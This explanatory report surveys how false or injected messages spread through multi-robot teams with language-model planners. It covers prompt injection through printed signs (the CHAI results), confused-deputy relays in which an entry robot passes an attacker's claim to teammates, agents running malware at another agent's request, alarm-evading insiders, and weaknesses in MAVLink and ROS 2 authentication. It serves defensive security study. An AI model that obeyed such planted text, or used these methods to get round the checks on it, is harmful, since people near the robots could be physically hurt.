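# False and unsafe messages in multi-robot and multi-platform teams

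## What do robots in a mixed team tell one another?

A multi-robot team is a group of robots that share a job and coordinate by exchanging messages. Many teams mix platforms, which are types of robot with their own hardware, software and maker, such as a particular drone or four-legged robot. In a mixed team, a drone might survey a site while a wheeled robot carries the load and a legged one climbs stairs. Researchers are building such teams for disaster response, infrastructure inspection and warehouse patrol.

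Each robot acts partly on reports, requests and commands from its teammates, so a bad message can cause physical harm. Message injection means getting a false or unauthorised message into the information a robot acts on. An attacker can use it to send a robot where it should not go without tampering with the robot's motors or software. An accidental camera error on a teammate can have the same effect.

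A robot that trusted only its own sensors would avoid false messages from its teammates, but it would do its job much worse. *Air-Ground Collaborative Vision-and-Language Navigation via Shared Bird's-Eye Maps* (2026) pairs a drone with a ground vehicle that sees only what is in front of it. The drone marks the vehicle's reported position and the target on an overhead map, and the vehicle uses that map to plan its route. According to the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), the ground vehicle alone succeeded in 12.0% of episodes, the drone alone in 60.0% and the full team in 77.0%. The team figure counts an episode as a success if either robot arrives, so it does not measure how much the vehicle itself improved. Sharing the overhead image without the drone's markings gave 65.0%, which suggests that the markings also helped. A bad message could corrupt this kind of information.

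### The messages of a real team

*Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a system named SPINE-HT on four platforms: the Clearpath Jackal (a small wheeled robot), the Clearpath Husky (a larger one that can climb kerbs and steep slopes), Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, and a drone flying at about 30 metres. The system's planner, the component that turns goals and reports into actions for one or more robots, is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a large language model (LLM) that receives the mission in ordinary English. In 16 real-world missions with two to four robots, the system succeeded 87.5% of the time.

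The robots share a map in the form of a graph whose nodes are places and objects. A link between two places means a robot can travel from one to the other, and a link between an object and a place means the object is visible from there. Most messages from the robots are edits to this graph. In one mission, the operator had reports of a chemical barrel near people. The Jackal sent an update that added a person to the map, with coordinates, and gave the Jackal's new location. The drone's update added two stretches of road and linked them. Robots also send status reports, for instance that a task failed because the path between two places was blocked.

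The planner, in turn, sends task assignments to the robots. Each assignment specifies a function from a fixed list, such as driving to a place or inspecting an object to answer a question, and may specify which robot should do it. After the two updates, the planner sent Spot to explore the first stretch of road and check the person for signs of harm. Spot came across the barrel on the way, and the planner gave inspecting it a higher priority. When Ravichandran and colleagues cut the robots' feedback to the planner on a subset of six missions, success fell from 100% to zero. Six missions is a small sample, but the result is hardly surprising because the planner starts with an incomplete map.

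In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, a 2025 paper from an overlapping group, a drone and a ground robot exchange maps whenever they have a connection. The robots in *HEROIC* (2026) relay what they learn in natural language. In *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) propose a stricter format for sensor observations: an identifier, the value, its source, a confidence level, the time, and a time to live, after which the message expires. These fields supply some of a message's provenance, the record of who made a claim, when, and on what evidence. The updates that Ravichandran and colleagues print identify the robot but give no confidence level or expiry time.

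A handoff transfers a task, an object or the control of a vehicle from one robot or operator to another, and it needs a request and an approval. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a task in which eight robots match items to carriers. A robot reports what an item is or what a carrier can take, or asks for a handoff, and another robot approves the handoff. A false approval in this task counts as harm even if no robot moves, because the wrong carrier now has the item.

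### ROS 2, MAVLink and the ground control station

ROS 2 is widely used robot software in which programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. A camera program publishes images on a topic, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives them. According to ROS 2's *About Topics*, the system is anonymous in the sense that subscribers generally use data without identifying the program that published it, although they can identify it. Engineers can therefore replace one camera program with another without changing the rest. The software enforces each field's type, such as whole number, but no automatic check enforces its meaning, such as radians per second. Programs also find one another automatically by advertising themselves to others in the same domain, a numbered partition of the network, according to ROS 2's *About Discovery*. ROS 2's *The ROS_DOMAIN_ID* states that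 all programs use domain 0 by default.

MAVLink is a message protocol used between many drones and their ground control stations. It dates from 2009, allows up to 255 systems on one network and connects components from different makers, according to its developer guide. A packet holds at most 255 bytes of content plus a number that identifies the sender. According to MAVLink's *Protocol Overview*, a drone broadcasts its position and attitude to anyone listening, while missions and commands go to a particular recipient and are resent if lost. A takeoff command, for example, carries up to seven numbers, and the drone acknowledges it, as described in *MAVLink Messaging* from PX4, an autopilot software for drones. A checksum reveals data damaged in transit. A cryptographic signature can help detect forged commands, but it is optional.

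A ground control station is a computer, such as a laptop or phone, from which people monitor and command drones. ArduPilot's guide *Choosing a Ground Station* describes software that displays a drone's live position, performance and often video, uploads missions, changes settings and can control the drone in flight. Some stations handle several drones at once. Control can also pass between stations. MAVLink's common message set includes a request to take control of a vehicle, and a matching reply accepts or denies the request.

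A mixed team usually needs translation between messaging systems. Borghoff and colleagues expect drones to use MAVLink, while ground robots may use ROS 2, MAVLink or a maker's own protocol. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop on the future of drones, lists the lack of standardised communication protocols as an obstacle to large fleets, in which drones from different operators will have to work together securely.

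### From the drone's camera to the ground robot's wheels

In the chemical-barrel mission, for example, the message about a stretch of road starts as an image. A segmentation model, which labels the parts of a picture, marks the road. The drone's mapping program takes the largest piece of road and picks the point farthest from anything that is not road. It then calculates the point's coordinates from the drone's position estimate, which combines GPS with motion sensors. At this stage, the rest of the team trusts that a ground robot can drive there and that the point is where the drone's position estimate puts it. Ravichandran and colleagues state that they assume consistent localisation across the robots.

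Software on the drone packs the point into a map entry and sends it by radio. In a team built on ROS 2, the sending is handled by middleware, the layer that carries messages between programs. SPINE-HT allows for robots that drop in and out of range, so an entry may be out of date when it arrives. The receiver also relies on the label that names the sender, and whether anything verifies that label depends on how engineers set up the link.

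At the base station, the entry becomes text in the LLM's input. The model's standing instructions are to "assume all provided data is in the required format". Entries can include a free-text description, which a vision-language model (an LLM that also takes images) sometimes writes from camera images. The operator's mission and the robots' descriptions therefore reach the LLM in the same text, and it has to identify which parts are orders.

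The planner now proposes a task, such as mapping the new stretch of road. Before the task is sent out, a separate program checks its preconditions, such as whether a path to the place exists. In the trials, this check stopped destinations that the LLM had invented. But it uses the shared map, which is built partly from the robots' reports, so a road that the drone reported by mistake would pass if it had the right links. Another program then assigns tasks to capable robots in a way that keeps the total travel distance low.

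The chosen robot receives a destination and does not check the reason for going there. Its navigation software, a ROS 2 package named Nav2, plans the movement and avoids obstacles. Motor controllers then turn the resulting speeds into motion, using legs for Spot, which got this task, and wheels for the Husky or the Jackal. A second robot's sensor examines the ground only at this stage. It can keep the robot from hitting a wall, but it cannot detect that the area is off limits or that the robot was needed somewhere else.

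### Three ways to arrange the language models

SPINE-HT uses one planning LLM for the whole team, while other designs give each robot its own. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) compared four arrangements in simulated warehouse tasks. Huang and colleagues later used three of them to study attacks, leaving out the one with a single central LLM and no dialogue. Suppose a drone, a wheeled carrier and a legged robot have to get a package through a yard with a north gate and a south gate.

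In peer dialogue (DMAS), each robot has its own LLM, and the robots take turns messaging one another directly, with no central coordinator. For example, the drone's model writes that the north gate is open and suggests that the carrier use it. The carrier's model adds its agreement. The legged robot's model receives both comments, offers to scout ahead, and issues the final plan with an action for each robot. If the drone was wrong about the gate, the legged robot's model receives the error twice, and the repetition can look like confirmation.

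Planner-first dialogue (HMAS-1) adds a central planner that proposes a plan before the robots discuss it. For example, the planner proposes sending the carrier to the north gate with the legged robot ahead of it. The drone's model replies that the north gate is blocked, the carrier's model switches to the south gate, and the legged robot's model finalizes the new plan. Huang and colleagues point out that the robots may treat the opening plan as a legitimate reference for the whole team, so they may give some of the same trust to a message framed as a refinement of it.

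In HMAS-2, the robots report to a central planner, which revises every robot's assignment. For example, the drone's model objects that the north gate is blocked, the planner issues a new plan, and the carrier's model accepts the south gate. This repeats until no robot objects. The carrier gets its new assignment from its usual planner and need not see the drone's claim that prompted it. SPINE-HT is similar, but its robots return map updates and task results and have no planning LLM of their own to raise objections.

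Chen and colleagues had a rule-based program check each plan before the robots acted. The program tested whether the plan had the correct format and used only available actions, but these tests would not reveal whether a gate was really blocked.

### Four kinds of bad message

The term "malicious messages" is often used for at least four different faults, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

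A message can be false. For example, a drone may tell a carrier robot that a yard is empty when people are working in it. The drone may be a genuine team member authorized to send such reports, so verifying its identity does not show that the report is true. The effect on the carrier is the same whether someone falsified the report or the drone's software misread a shadow.

A command can also be unauthorised, meaning that its sender had no right to give it. If a stranger uses a laptop to order the drone to land, the order is unauthorised even if landing is safe and the order contains no false statement.

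The reverse also happens when the rightful operator orders the carrier across the yard at full speed while people are there. This command is authorised but unsafe. Borghoff and colleagues' design checks authorisation and safety separately. A supervisor must authorise each mission, so sensor evidence alone cannot launch one. Even after authorisation, separate circuits on each vehicle can block a motor command that breaches a physical limit. They present this as an architecture and have not measured how well it works at scale.

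The last kind is text that an LLM mistakes for an instruction. Putting text in a model's input to cause this mistake is called prompt injection. For example, a robot may see a sign in the yard that is worded as an order and copy the words into a map description. The description is accurate, and it becomes a problem only if the planner acts on the order. Teams without language models do not have this problem, though they can have all the others.

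One incident can pass through several of these. Huang and colleagues describe a version of the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider gets a trusted party to misuse its authority. A robot may refuse an unsafe request from a stranger but accept the same content as a teammate's report or a planner's update. For example, the wording on a sign could lead the drone's model to report that the yard is clear, and the planner could then send the carrier through. The carrier would receive a correctly formed command from its rightful planner, with no trace of the sign in it.

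## Who could put a false or unsafe message into the team?

A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows, wants, can reach and cannot do. These details matter because a defence that stops one attacker may not stop another. For example, digital signatures let a team reject messages from a stranger with a radio, but not from someone who controls a teammate and its key. Research on drones and robot teams covers at least six kinds of attacker.

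| Attacker | Can reach | Knows | Cannot do | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone within radio range | The link between a drone and its ground control station | Message formats and timing | Produce a valid signature without the key | To redirect the drone while it appears normal |
| Someone who can talk to one entry robot | That robot's voice or text interface | Roughly how the team communicates, but not positions, task states or model internals | Message other robots or trigger their actions directly | Unsafe action across the team |
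| Someone who places text in view of a camera | Signs, posters and other surfaces | The robot's task and its model's standing instructions | Touch the robot or break into its software | A wrong decision, such as landing on a crowded roof |
| Someone who controls a ground control station | Any command the station can send | The commands and settings the drone accepts | Rewrite the flight control software | Sabotage through valid commands |
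| An insider robot | Its normal channel to teammates or the planner | Its own observations, the task and the message format | Alter the messaging software or take over the central planner | Unsafe action by the other robots |
| An insider that must avoid alarms | The measurements it shares | The alarm's settings and which robots talk to each other, but not honest robots' future readings | Break the message format or set off an alarm | Less accurate shared information |

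### A stranger with a radio or a voice

An attacker within radio range can pose as a drone's ground control station. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) concludes that the attacker must know the message formats and timing but doesn't need a flaw in the drone's own software. The attacker can also forge routine status messages to hide the takeover. Both depend on weak or missing authentication on the radio link.

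A more limited attacker can only talk to one robot. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who speaks or types to the entry robot and sees only its replies and the team's visible behaviour. This is plausible for a robot with a voice interface, such as Unitree's four-legged Go2, which they use in their experiments.

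Huang and colleagues' later paper, *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, assumes that this attacker also knows the team's general arrangement, such as whether it uses peer dialogue or a central planner. They assume this because a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret, and because earlier research found that outsiders can infer a hidden communication structure from a system's answers. The attacker can still contact only the entry robot, so that robot has to accept a false claim and pass it on before the claim can do harm elsewhere.

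### Text that a camera reads

An attacker can also leave a message in the robot's surroundings. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied signs that mislead vehicles controlled by vision-language models. Their attacker may put up a sign but may not touch the vehicle or alter its camera feed. The attacker can test signs on the same model beforehand and knows the general scene, but not the exact picture the camera will take. They also assume that the attacker knows the model's standing instructions. This is a generous assumption, although they point out that product documents or leaks often reveal these instructions.

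CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", designs a sign in two stages. A language model proposes short phrases and revises them based on how the target model responds. A search program then chooses a phrase and its colours together, looking for one sign that works on many images. In one driving example, a sign failed in its original colours but succeeded when the same word was shown in different colours.

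The researchers tested three tasks. In the landing task, a drone must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing, and the attacker has put the sign on the crowded one. In the driving task, a car waits at a crossing while pedestrians walk in front of it, and the sign is meant to make it move. In the tracking task, a drone looks for a police car, and the attacker labels a civilian car so that the drone follows it. The target models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with downloadable weights.

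| Task | GPT-4o, images used to design the sign | GPT-4o, new images | InternVL, images used to design the sign | InternVL, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 72.8% | 71.4% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 81.8% | 81.9% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

These are the shares of images on which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The paper's introduction and UC Santa Cruz's press release, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, give a success rate of up to 95.5% on aerial object tracking, but the detailed results in the paper's current version reach 92.5%.

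InternVL's figures also include ordinary mistakes. On new driving images, it gave the attacker's answer 33.1% of the time without a sign, so the sign added about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate without a sign was 2.1% on the same task and zero on the other two.

Most of these tests used still images, but two experiments let the model's decision move a vehicle. In a flight simulator, a drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When the researchers put a sign on the debris-covered roof, the drone went there in 92% of runs. The other experiment used printed signs and a small robotic car. With GPT-4o in control, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time when the sign was on another vehicle and 92.5% when it stood nearby, compared with 4.3% without a sign. In one case GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision and then gave the sign as a reason to continue.

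Ordinary notes work less well. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables. Over 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. The models planned from photographs, so the arm never moved. Their explanations nearly always mentioned the note when an attack succeeded, but often also mentioned it when the model followed the original task.

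Models newer than GPT-4o may also be misled by such signs. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested misleading scene text on 12 general-purpose vision-language models, though for wearable devices rather than robots. Larger models were generally easier to mislead, and Gemini 3 was among the most susceptible.

Robots told to ignore all written text would miss genuine instructions. Burbano and colleagues point out that self-driving cars already struggle with road workers who direct traffic using signs. Authenticating every instruction would not solve this, because a robot in a public street or a disaster zone cannot know in advance everyone who may legitimately direct it.

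The CHAI experiments involved single vehicles, so they do not show what happens to teammates. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) provides some evidence on this. It injected text into a multi-robot system through both task instructions and the robots' perception, and found that an attack on one robot's model could spread to others through shared parts of their prompts.

### An attacker with valid credentials

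Attackers can compromise a ground control station much as they would an office computer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) lists phishing, malware and remote access among the methods. Even a fully autonomous drone has people who plan its missions, and an attacker can target them.

In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can send correctly formed, authenticated commands, such as a disgruntled employee. The attacker might order a drone to open its parachute while it is still climbing. This command would pass authentication but endanger the drone. The researchers call these attacks stealthy because each command looks normal. If one station handles several drones, compromising it could affect much of the team.

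An honest operator can cause similar trouble. Amorim and colleagues describe an incident in which a pilot re-sent a drone's waypoints, which caused errors, and then uploaded a second mission. The drone began the new mission but later started behaving as if it were flying the old one.

Huang and colleagues assume that an insider attacker has taken over or impersonated one of the team's robots and can use that robot's normal messages and actions. The attacker learns about the other robots only through ordinary coordination, but does not need an entry robot to repeat the false messages.

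A false message can also consist of sensor data. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes a robot running a tampered third-party ROS 2 package that has only ordinary software privileges. The package changes what the robot does and replaces its outgoing camera images and joint readings with fake ones that match the assigned task. To a teammate or operator who relies on this data, the robot appears to be doing its job correctly. The attack works only if no independent sensor continuously monitors the robot.

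An insider that lies too much may give itself away. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026) therefore adds a constraint: the compromised robot must keep its false measurements from setting off the team's alarms. At a point *p* on the map, it reports

*v*(*p*) + *δ*(*p*) + *ε*,

where *v*(*p*) is the true value, *ε* is ordinary sensor noise and *δ*(*p*) is an error the attacker chooses. The attacker knows how the alarm works and what its thresholds are. It does not know what honest robots will measure next, so it cannot be sure which lies they will check. When the compromised robot is itself the checker, it has already seen the other robot's measurement and can report a matching value to gain that robot's trust.

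### The confused deputy

Attackers without valid credentials can sometimes use a teammate's by making it a "confused deputy", which misuses its privileges because it cannot determine whose authority applies to a request. The term comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy, which *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) cites.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example from office software. A user asks an AI assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The assistant passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only gave permission to read. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The payment service correctly identifies the finance agent but cannot detect that the request came from an email.

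Suppose a visitor in a warehouse tells a carrier robot to enter a restricted aisle, and the carrier refuses. The visitor then tells a drone that the aisle has been cleared for traffic. If the drone's model accepts this and reports it to the team, the carrier receives it as a teammate's status update and may enter the aisle. The visitor has no more authority than before, but the update doesn't identify the visitor as the source of the claim.

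Language models may be especially prone to this mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to their training, which generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. They tend to treat a request from another agent as approved. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that an agent with few permissions can therefore get an agent with more permissions to carry out an unauthorised action.

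Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested this with software agents in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They tried to get 18 models to run malware by asking directly, by hiding the request in a document the agent would retrieve, and by having another agent ask. The direct request worked on 17 models, the hidden request on 15, and the other agent's request on all 18. Only one model refused the direct request but obeyed another agent, and three resisted the document but not the agent. The experiment therefore shows that the effect exists, but it gives little evidence of how often an otherwise careful model would be fooled this way, and it involved no robots.

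### Why robot-to-robot messages need their own checks

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that malicious reports from teammates need their own category, separate from prompt injection, even though such a report may look much like any other input text to a language-model planner. Their survey classifies attacks by attack surface, the earliest point at which an attacker can directly make the system's information untrustworthy. Messages between robots are one of 12 such surfaces.

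They argue that the receiver of a teammate's message must establish who issued it, whether that robot had the authority to issue it, and whether independent evidence supports it, even when the claim is plausible. If a planner instead treats each robot as a trusted sensor, an attacker who compromises one robot gains a route to the rest.

The three checks catch different attackers. Verifying the sender would expose someone with a radio who pretends to be a teammate. Checking authority would stop a drone from approving a handoff that only the carrier may approve. To catch a false report from a genuine teammate that is entitled to send it, the receiver needs evidence from another source, such as a different robot's camera.

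The category's boundaries are unclear. In the entry-robot attack, the attacker first acts on the robot's instruction channel, so the attack starts there by the survey's definition. Liu and colleagues discuss it under messages between robots, but they allow a study to have more than one label. The checks are useful in either case because the false claim still has to pass from one robot to another.

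Few researchers have studied messages between robots as an attack surface. Four of the survey's 58 attack records involve such messages, while 29 involve cameras and other sensors. Four of its 61 defence records cover messages between robots. Liu and colleagues caution that these counts measure research attention, not danger.

### What the threat models leave out

Huang and colleagues and *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* each assume one compromised robot. Two compromised robots could confirm each other's false reports, which would defeat a check that relies on a second opinion. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) assumes an attacker who controls an unknown group of robots that coordinate, know the system in detail and can send any message. Computer scientists call participants "Byzantine" if they may behave in any way, including lying. But the paper also assumes a fixed team whose members have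 identities from a trusted authority, so the attacker cannot invent extra robots. That assumption is harder to meet when robots from several owners join and leave.

*Lie Rarely, Lie Big* also leaves out the team's response. Its robots keep trust scores for their neighbours but never act on them, whereas a real team might stop listening to a robot with a low score.

The radio attacker in the table has no valid key, but a tampered software update could provide the attacker with one. *SoK* (2026), a review of robot security, describes work by Sakib and colleagues on a tampered package for SROS2, the security tools for ROS 2. The package leaked the robots' credentials, which let an attacker send false commands or sensor data that passed authentication. If several robots installed the same update, the attacker could gain several insiders at once.

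The entry-robot and insider models exclude attackers who tamper with the messaging software or the central planner. *SoK* includes attackers who intercept or change messages between a robot and an outside reasoning service. A team whose planner runs in the cloud depends on such a connection, and an attacker who controlled it could change the plan without deceiving any robot.

CHAI assumes that the camera works properly and reads the sign correctly, so it does not cover an attacker who corrupts the image itself, for instance with light or a specially designed pattern. Amorim and colleagues' model of a compromised station is broader in one respect, because the attacker may also control some of the drone's other software, such as its network drivers. But it covers only a single drone, not what happens when teammates act on that drone's reports.

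## Can commands be forged on the links between robots?

Commands can be forged in many teams because the receiver does not check who sent them. MAVLink and ROS 2 can both check the sender, but this check is off by default in ROS 2 and in one of the two main drone autopilots that use MAVLink.

MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes how version 2 of the protocol lets a receiver verify that a message comes from a trusted source. Version 1 does not support signatures, according to an older edition of MAVLink's guide. A version 1 packet includes a number for the sender, but a stranger with a radio can enter the ground control station's number, and the drone cannot detect the forgery.

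Version 2 helps only if someone turns signing on. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the PX4 autopilot has signing disabled by default and so accepts every message. Signing requires both a setting and a secret key. If an operator changes the setting but never loads a key, the drone still accepts every message, even though its configuration looks secure.

In March 2026 this default, which leaves MAVLink messages unsigned, received an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Without signing, anyone who can reach a drone's MAVLink interface can send it any message, including one that opens a command line on the drone. MITRE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) credits Dolev Aviv of the company Cyviation with reporting the vulnerability and lists no known exploitation at the time. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, rates its severity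 at 9.8 out of 10. A drone stays exposed until its owner turns signing on.

The other widely used autopilot, ArduPilot, runs on more than a million vehicles, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*. The paper cites experiments in which Kwon and colleagues found that a remote attacker could disable a drone's mission or make the drone hover by injecting packets into an unprotected link. Drone controllers typically treat the commands they receive as trustworthy, so a forged command is unlikely to be detected later.

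ROS 2 also leaves its security features off by default. Any program that joins the same domain can then publish on a topic, including one that carries speed commands to the wheels. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. An attacker on a nearby network could publish control messages to it without authentication. Those messages used DDS, the messaging standard on which ROS 2 usually runs, but the fault was in Unitree's software, not in ROS 2.

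### Inside a MAVLink signature

A signed MAVLink packet is an ordinary packet with 13 more bytes at the end. They hold three fields.

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Link ID | 8 bits | The channel that carries the packet, such as Wi-Fi or a telemetry radio |
| Timestamp | 48 bits | Time since 1 January 2015, in steps of 10 microseconds |
| Signature | 48 bits | A shortened hash of the packet and the secret key |

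A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length, and changing one bit of the input changes the result unpredictably. MAVLink uses a standard one, SHA-256, and keeps only the first 48 of its 256 bits:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + content + checksum + link ID + timestamp)

The plus signs mean that the parts are joined end to end. Both ends of the link store the 32-byte key. The receiver repeats the calculation with its copy and discards the packet if the result differs. Someone who intercepts a packet and changes the destination in it cannot work out the matching signature without the key.

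The timestamp protects against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again later. Each message must have a later timestamp than the one before it, so the receiver discards a packet whose timestamp is older than the last one from the same sender on the same link. It also discards a packet whose timestamp is more than a minute behind its own clock. The receiver tracks each link separately because a slow radio may deliver a message after Wi-Fi has delivered a newer one.

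Is 48 bits enough? There are 2^48 possible signatures, about 281 trillion, so a forged packet with a random signature has a 1 in 281 trillion chance of passing. For *n* attempts the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 2^−48)^*n*,

which is close to *n*/2^48 as long as *n* is much smaller than 2^48. An attacker who sent 1,000 forged packets a second for a whole day would make 86.4 million attempts and have about a 1 in 3.3 million chance of getting a single command through. Reaching an even chance at that rate would take around 6,200 years.

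Guessing the key can be much easier than guessing a signature. MAVLink lets an operator make the key by hashing a typed phrase with SHA-256. Signing does not encrypt the packets, so an eavesdropper can record a few signed ones and test possible phrases against them without transmitting. A phrase of eight random lower-case letters has 26^8, or about 209 billion, possibilities. A computer testing a billion a second would try them all in about three and a half minutes. A randomly generated 32-byte key removes this problem.

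Replay protection also depends on the drone saving its timestamp. MAVLink recommends doing this at least once a minute. PX4 does it when someone loads a key and after an orderly shutdown, but most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. After a restart, the stored time is therefore usually when the key was loaded, and the drone could treat a recorded command as new until it gets a more recent time.

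Even with signing on, PX4 accepts unsigned reports about nearby aircraft and unsigned collision warnings, because the equipment that sends them may not support signing. This is reasonable, since ignoring a genuine collision warning could be fatal, but it lets a stranger send the drone false information even if they can no longer send it orders. A receiver may also accept version 1 packets if its owner allows unsigned messages, according to the MAVLink library documentation in Docs.rs' *mavlink-core 0.18.0*.

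### What a shared key cannot prove

If three drones and a ground control station share a key, an attacker who takes over one drone can write the station's number in a packet's header, calculate a correct signature and order the other two drones to land. The signature shows only that someone with the key produced the packet, not which key holder it was, whether that holder had the right to give the order, or whether a report in the packet is true.

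If each drone shared a different key with the station, the damage would be limited, because a captured drone's key could not be used to command the others. The MAVLink protocol allows a system to store several keys, although its standard C and Python libraries support one per link. Direct messages between robots are harder to protect this way, because every pair needs its own key. A team of *n* robots has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten robots would need 45 keys.

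Someone also has to load and replace those keys. PX4 accepts a new key only over a USB cable, so an attacker can't change it by radio. It stores the key on the drone's memory card, where anyone with the card can read it. If a drone crashes and a stranger picks it up, its owner should assume the key has leaked and replace it by cable on every other vehicle that uses it.

### SROS2

SROS2, the security tools for ROS 2, avoids the shared key. Each program, or group of programs, gets its own private key and a certificate, a statement of its identity signed by an authority the team trusts. When two programs connect, each proves that it holds the private key matching its certificate. They can then encrypt their messages and detect any changes to them.

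The authority also signs a list of permissions for each certificate. A camera program might have permission to publish images but not speed commands. If an attacker takes over that program, the other programs should reject its speed commands but will still accept its images. MAVLink's signature has no equivalent list.

An operator can choose whether a program without valid security files refuses to start or starts without protection. The second option is convenient during development and easy to leave on by accident. The certificates are only as safe as the software that handles them, as Sakib and colleagues' tampered package showed. Robots from different owners also need an authority that all the owners accept.

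A team that uses both ROS 2 and MAVLink is also vulnerable at the program that translates between them. This translator checks the ROS 2 sender's certificate, then writes a new MAVLink packet and signs it with the MAVLink key. The drone can verify that the packet came from the translator, but it has to trust the translator about who gave the original order. An attacker who controls the translator can send the drone orders that appear to come from any ROS 2 sender.

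### Robot vacuums that could command one another

The permission list matters as much as the certificate, as a flaw in Shark robot vacuums showed in 2026. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 extracted the genuine certificate that one vacuum used to connect to Amazon's cloud, and found that it could also be used to send messages to other people's vacuums. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), the certificate was valid for any Shark device in the same cloud region. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a security tester who calls this an "authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The cloud service checked which vacuum was connecting but did not limit what that vacuum could do.

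The researcher demonstrated the takeover on two vacuums bought for the test, using the first one's certificate to control the second. Over 24 hours, the researcher also saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those devices sent a reply linked to the command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) stresses that nobody hacked those 674,000 machines, so the possible scale is inferred from the two-vacuum test.

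The maker, SharkNinja, acknowledged the report in March, according to CyberInsider, but had not fixed the flaw when the researcher published it on 13 July. The company fixed its cloud service a week later, so owners did not need to install anything. It told reporters it had "completely addressed" the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

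DJI's Romo vacuums had a similar fault. The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a vacuum with a game controller and obtained a security token meant to prove ownership of that one device (Fortune, 2026). DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries and gave him access to their live cameras, microphones and floor plans. He reported the fault and did not exploit it.

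In both cases the commands went through a maker's cloud service rather than directly from robot to robot, and the vacuums were not working as a team. But a fleet of delivery robots or drones may use the same kind of service, and the same mistake there would let one captured robot send commands to the rest.

### Unitree's Bluetooth flaws

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners of Unitree robots use to set up Wi-Fi. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1 as affected models that share software. The Bluetooth messages were encrypted, but the keys were built into the robots' software, and Makris had already published them. An attacker within Bluetooth range could gain complete control of the robot.

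The researchers called the flaw "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. They inferred this from how the flaw works. The demonstration they released only rebooted a robot, as Makris explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). On 29 September 2025, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to robots soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network.

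A second set of flaws, UniBLEed, provided some evidence of spread. Olivier Laflamme published them in August 2026 after about three months of work on the G1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) covers the Bluetooth part, which affects the G1 EDU's software up to version 1.5.2 and can be exploited without pairing or a password. An important part of the problem was that Unitree's cloud service would release a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that the person owned the robot.

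Laflamme tested robot-to-robot spread on two G1s in one room. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, concludes that it is still unclear how far an attack would spread in a warehouse or laboratory. A test with two robots can show that an attack spreads from one to the next, but not how it would spread among dozens of robots that move about, lose their connection or run different software versions.

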